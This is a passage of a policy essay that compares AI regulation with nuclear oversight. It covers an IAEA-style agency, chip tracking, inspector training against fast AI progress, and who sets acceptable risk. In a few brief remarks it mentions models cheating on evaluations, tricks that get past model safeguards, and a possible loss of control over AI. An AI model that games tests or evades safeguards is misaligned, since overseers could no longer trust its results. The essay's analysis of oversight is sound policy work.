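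Hatz thinks these criticisms miss much of what the comparison is for. Researchers can take useful concepts from nuclear history, learn which policies failed, or use it to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss, even if AI isn't very similar to nuclear technology. She accepts that copying a policy directly requires a closer resemblance. The argument from precedent is nearer to copying, since its conclusion is that AI should have a kind of regulator that already exists for reactors, so her defence of the comparison gives it little support.

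The review may also make the comparison look more popular among researchers than it is. Hatz left out works that didn't examine a nuclear case or theory in enough depth, and works that made no recommendations for AI. Both rules are reasonable in a search for lessons, but they probably excluded some critics who thought there were no lessons to find.

### The dispute over an IAEA for AI

In 2023, OpenAI's leaders suggested an international AI body like the IAEA, and researchers have discussed the idea often since. Its supporters want an agency that would set safety standards, do technical research and check that countries follow the rules.

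The agency Belfield proposes would work mainly by keeping track of chips. Training the largest models takes huge, expensive data centres that are hard to hide. Many steps in the supply chain for AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive nuclear goods that exporting countries control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Only countries that accepted the agency's checks could buy the best chips. The agency would also promote AI research and share its benefits. The IAEA similarly combines oversight with promotion, but so did the Japanese ministry that regulated the Fukushima plant.

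Critics reply that software spreads much more easily than uranium. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's diplomatic academy, told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that this made an IAEA for AI unlikely. Hatz reports that even researchers who favour controls on chips acknowledge that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that anyone who obtains a trained model's weights can copy them. Belfield accepts that his plan would be much less attractive if developers learned to train powerful models with less computing power or across many scattered sites.

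Counting chips also requires different skills from judging a model. An inspector might confirm that a data centre contains 100,000 chips without knowing whether the model trained on them could help somebody make a biological weapon. An international agency would therefore need evaluators as well as inspectors, and it would compete for evaluators with governments that already can't hire enough.

The IAEA's difficulties in Iran suggest that its main problem might be access rather than expertise. Its inspectors know how to measure enriched uranium, but they have to be able to reach it. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due to visit the next day, but military attacks on Iran's nuclear sites prevented the visit. In November 2026 the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the plant was, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026).

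Political support for some kind of international oversight is growing. In September 2026 a candidate for UN secretary-general called for AI rules like those for nuclear weapons (AFP, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). On 23 November Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework with independent oversight and more openness about serious incidents and near misses (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next steps are an informal meeting of the General Assembly on 15 December and a conference in May 2027 (Biometric Update, *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*).

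International agreement on nuclear controls took much longer than a year. In 1946 the United States proposed putting dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. According to one study in Hatz's review, the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. On this account, the major powers probably won't reach a similar agreement on AI until they see a common benefit in restraint. The United States and China are still competing for the lead. Many researchers therefore expect several overlapping bodies to share the work, and don't recommend copying the IAEA or any other single institution.

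### Can regulators learn enough before the first disaster?

Much of what nuclear and aviation regulators know came from accidents. The United States improved reactor operator training after Three Mile Island, and Congress changed the rules on delegation after the two 737 MAX crashes. Critics of the argument from precedent can therefore claim that accidents made these industries safe, and that the experts mainly wrote down the lessons. An AI regulator would lack that history even if it hired good people.

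This is most worrying if the first serious AI accident could be very large. Robinson thinks a major loss of control over AI would do much more harm than a single meltdown, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as writing that OpenAI "has thrived by trial and error", but he thinks it now needs to get things nearly perfect on the first try.

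If he is right, a regulator needs more expertise than the NRC had in its early years, because it has to learn from tests, near misses and its own research. But the precedents provide little evidence that this would be enough. Nuclear weapons are the closest case, since no accident has caused a nuclear explosion. Even there, officials set numerical safety limits only after bombers had crashed.

A government in this position should also limit the harm its own mistakes could do. It could require developers to release a model in stages or keep it off the live internet during tests. Biometric Update describes a proposal by Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University, who argues that releasing a sufficiently capable model creates a new threat before any reportable incident has occurred. Under his proposal, developers of models with serious hacking abilities would confidentially notify a regulator, assess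 and reduce the risks, and give different users different levels of access. He doesn't want a licensing system.

AI's harms may instead prove mostly small and frequent. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor come close to this view. They regard AI as a "normal technology" whose effects will spread over decades, and they want governments to focus on making society resilient. If most harms are small and frequent, a regulator could learn from them as aviation regulators did, but faster.

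If an AI agent causes a minor harm once in every 100,000 uses, and people use it a million times a day, it will cause about 300 incidents a month. An update that raised the rate of harm by half would increase the monthly total to about 450. Chance alone would usually change the total by only 17 or so, so a statistician who knew little about AI could see that something had gone wrong. Courts and insurers would also have enough cases to work with. Specialists would still have to find the cause, but the regulator would need fewer of them.

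Rare disasters don't produce data like this. If the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year, a country has a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one. If it is 5% a year, the country still has a 60% chance. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore do little to show which figure was right, so officials would have to rely on experts' analysis of how one might happen.

The incidents of 2026 fit both views. They were fairly frequent and did limited damage, but the stuck valve at Davis-Besse in 1977 also did limited damage, and a similar failure contributed to the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Governments have to choose their staff before they know which view is right. A government that prepares for a catastrophe and sees only minor harms will have spent too much on specialists and perhaps delayed some useful products, but one that prepares only for minor harms may not have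 time to hire specialists if a catastrophe comes.

### Would inspectors be out of date before they qualified?

NRC inspectors have up to two years to qualify. Suppose an AI regulator allows the same time, and the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months. Over two years, that length would double six times, a 64-fold increase. If AI could complete a one-hour task when a trainee started, it could complete a 64-hour task, about eight working days, when the trainee finished.

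| Time for task length to double | Doublings in two years | Total increase | Task length if it starts at one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 | 64 times | 64 hours |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 11 times | 11 hours |
| 12 months | 2 | 4 times | 4 hours |

At the fastest of these rates, models would reach 16-hour tasks after 16 months. METR's set of software tasks includes very few that long, so trainees who had learned to use it would need new tests before they qualified. Even if the pace slowed to one doubling a year, the regulator would regularly have to replace many of its tests.

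A 64-fold increase in task length doesn't mean that inspectors have 64 times as much to learn. But some of their knowledge would go out of date very quickly, including how a particular model cheats, which tricks get past its safeguards, which benchmarks are still difficult and which harness brings out the model's best performance. An inspector who relied on last year's answers might do worse than one who knew they had changed.

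Other knowledge would last much longer. Inspectors will still need to know how leaving out failed runs can distort an average, why a test with 60 questions gives an uncertain result, and how to tell whether someone has answered their question or avoided it. They will also need to understand computer security, know what a complete log looks like, and remember which developers have been candid. The second level of competence mostly requires these skills, while repeating tests and doing original research depend more on current knowledge.

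AI inspectors therefore shouldn't train for two years before starting work. A regulator could teach the lasting skills in about six months, during which task length would grow less than threefold at the fastest rate. Inspectors could learn the rest by testing new models alongside experienced colleagues, and they would have to keep learning after that. If the 71 people in the EU AI Office's two enforcement units each spent one day a week on this, the office would lose the equivalent of about 14 full-time staff. That is expensive for such a small team, but employing inspectors whose knowledge is out of date also costs money.

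The same progress could help regulators, since AI tools can already search logs for suspicious behaviour. But the best tools may come from the companies under inspection, and somebody has to check that they work.

UK AISI has recruited people who understand current models, which is the best evidence that a government can. A regulator without AISI's freedom over pay might struggle to do the same.

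### Who decides how much risk is acceptable?

Experts can estimate a risk, but they can't determine whether it is worth taking. If each of the roughly 95 US power reactors only just met the NRC's benchmark of one core damage accident in 10,000 years, the country could expect about one such accident a century. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on how people value cheap electricity, clean air and the safety of those who live near the plants. After Fukushima, Germany closed eight reactors and France kept its own running, although both countries had good nuclear engineers.

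Technical knowledge hasn't produced agreement about AI either. Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for slower development in September 2026, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wanted to continue at a fast pace, according to Digi24's *Șeful ONU cere un mecanism internațional pentru controlul riscurilor inteligenței artificiale*. All five can consult excellent engineers and have money at stake. An evaluator could tell them how well a model finds software flaws, but not whether faster medical research justifies a greater risk of cyberattacks.

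Christensen and Holst, who study the role of experts in democracies, distinguish this democratic objection to expert power from doubts about how much experts know. British officials learned about the limits of expert knowledge after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, when radioactive rain fell on the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. Government scientists expected the contamination of sheep to pass within weeks, but the farmers correctly predicted that it would last for years. The legal scholar Ari Waldman uses the case in *The Physicist and the Sheep Farmer* to argue that policymakers should neither obey experts blindly nor treat every opinion as equally good.

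Official experts may also overlook some of what people care about. Van Zwanenberg's *The Unravelling of Technocratic Orthodoxy?* describes disputes over technology, from nuclear tests in the 1950s to genetically modified crops, in which critics complained that official knowledge reflected a narrow point of view. An AI regulator made up entirely of machine learning researchers could have the same weakness. Nurses and teachers, for example, may notice harms that the researchers' tests don't measure.

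These are strong reasons not to let specialists make the final decision alone, but weaker reasons for a regulator to do without them, because value judgements are often hidden in technical choices. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended heavily on how METR scored cheating, and whether to use the more cautious figure is partly a question about how much risk to accept. A legislator who sees only one number won't know that there was a choice. OpenAI also set its own danger thresholds, and if nobody in government can explain what they allow, the public has in effect accepted the company's view of acceptable risk.

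Elected politicians' job of setting the limit would overlap in practice with experts' job of measuring whether a model exceeds it. Since AI has no agreed measure of risk, a law would probably have to forbid something like "substantial" help with biological weapons, and officials would have to decide what counts as substantial. Officials could publish their reasons and any disagreements among their staff, much as the NRC's advisory committee publishes its conclusions, so that politicians could change the limit if they disliked the result.

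The NRC deals with this partly by having its commissioners make the most important decisions after hearing from the staff. The president nominates the commissioners and the Senate confirms them, so elected politicians have some influence over how much risk the agency accepts. But commissioners who fear being fired may also change how they interpret the evidence.
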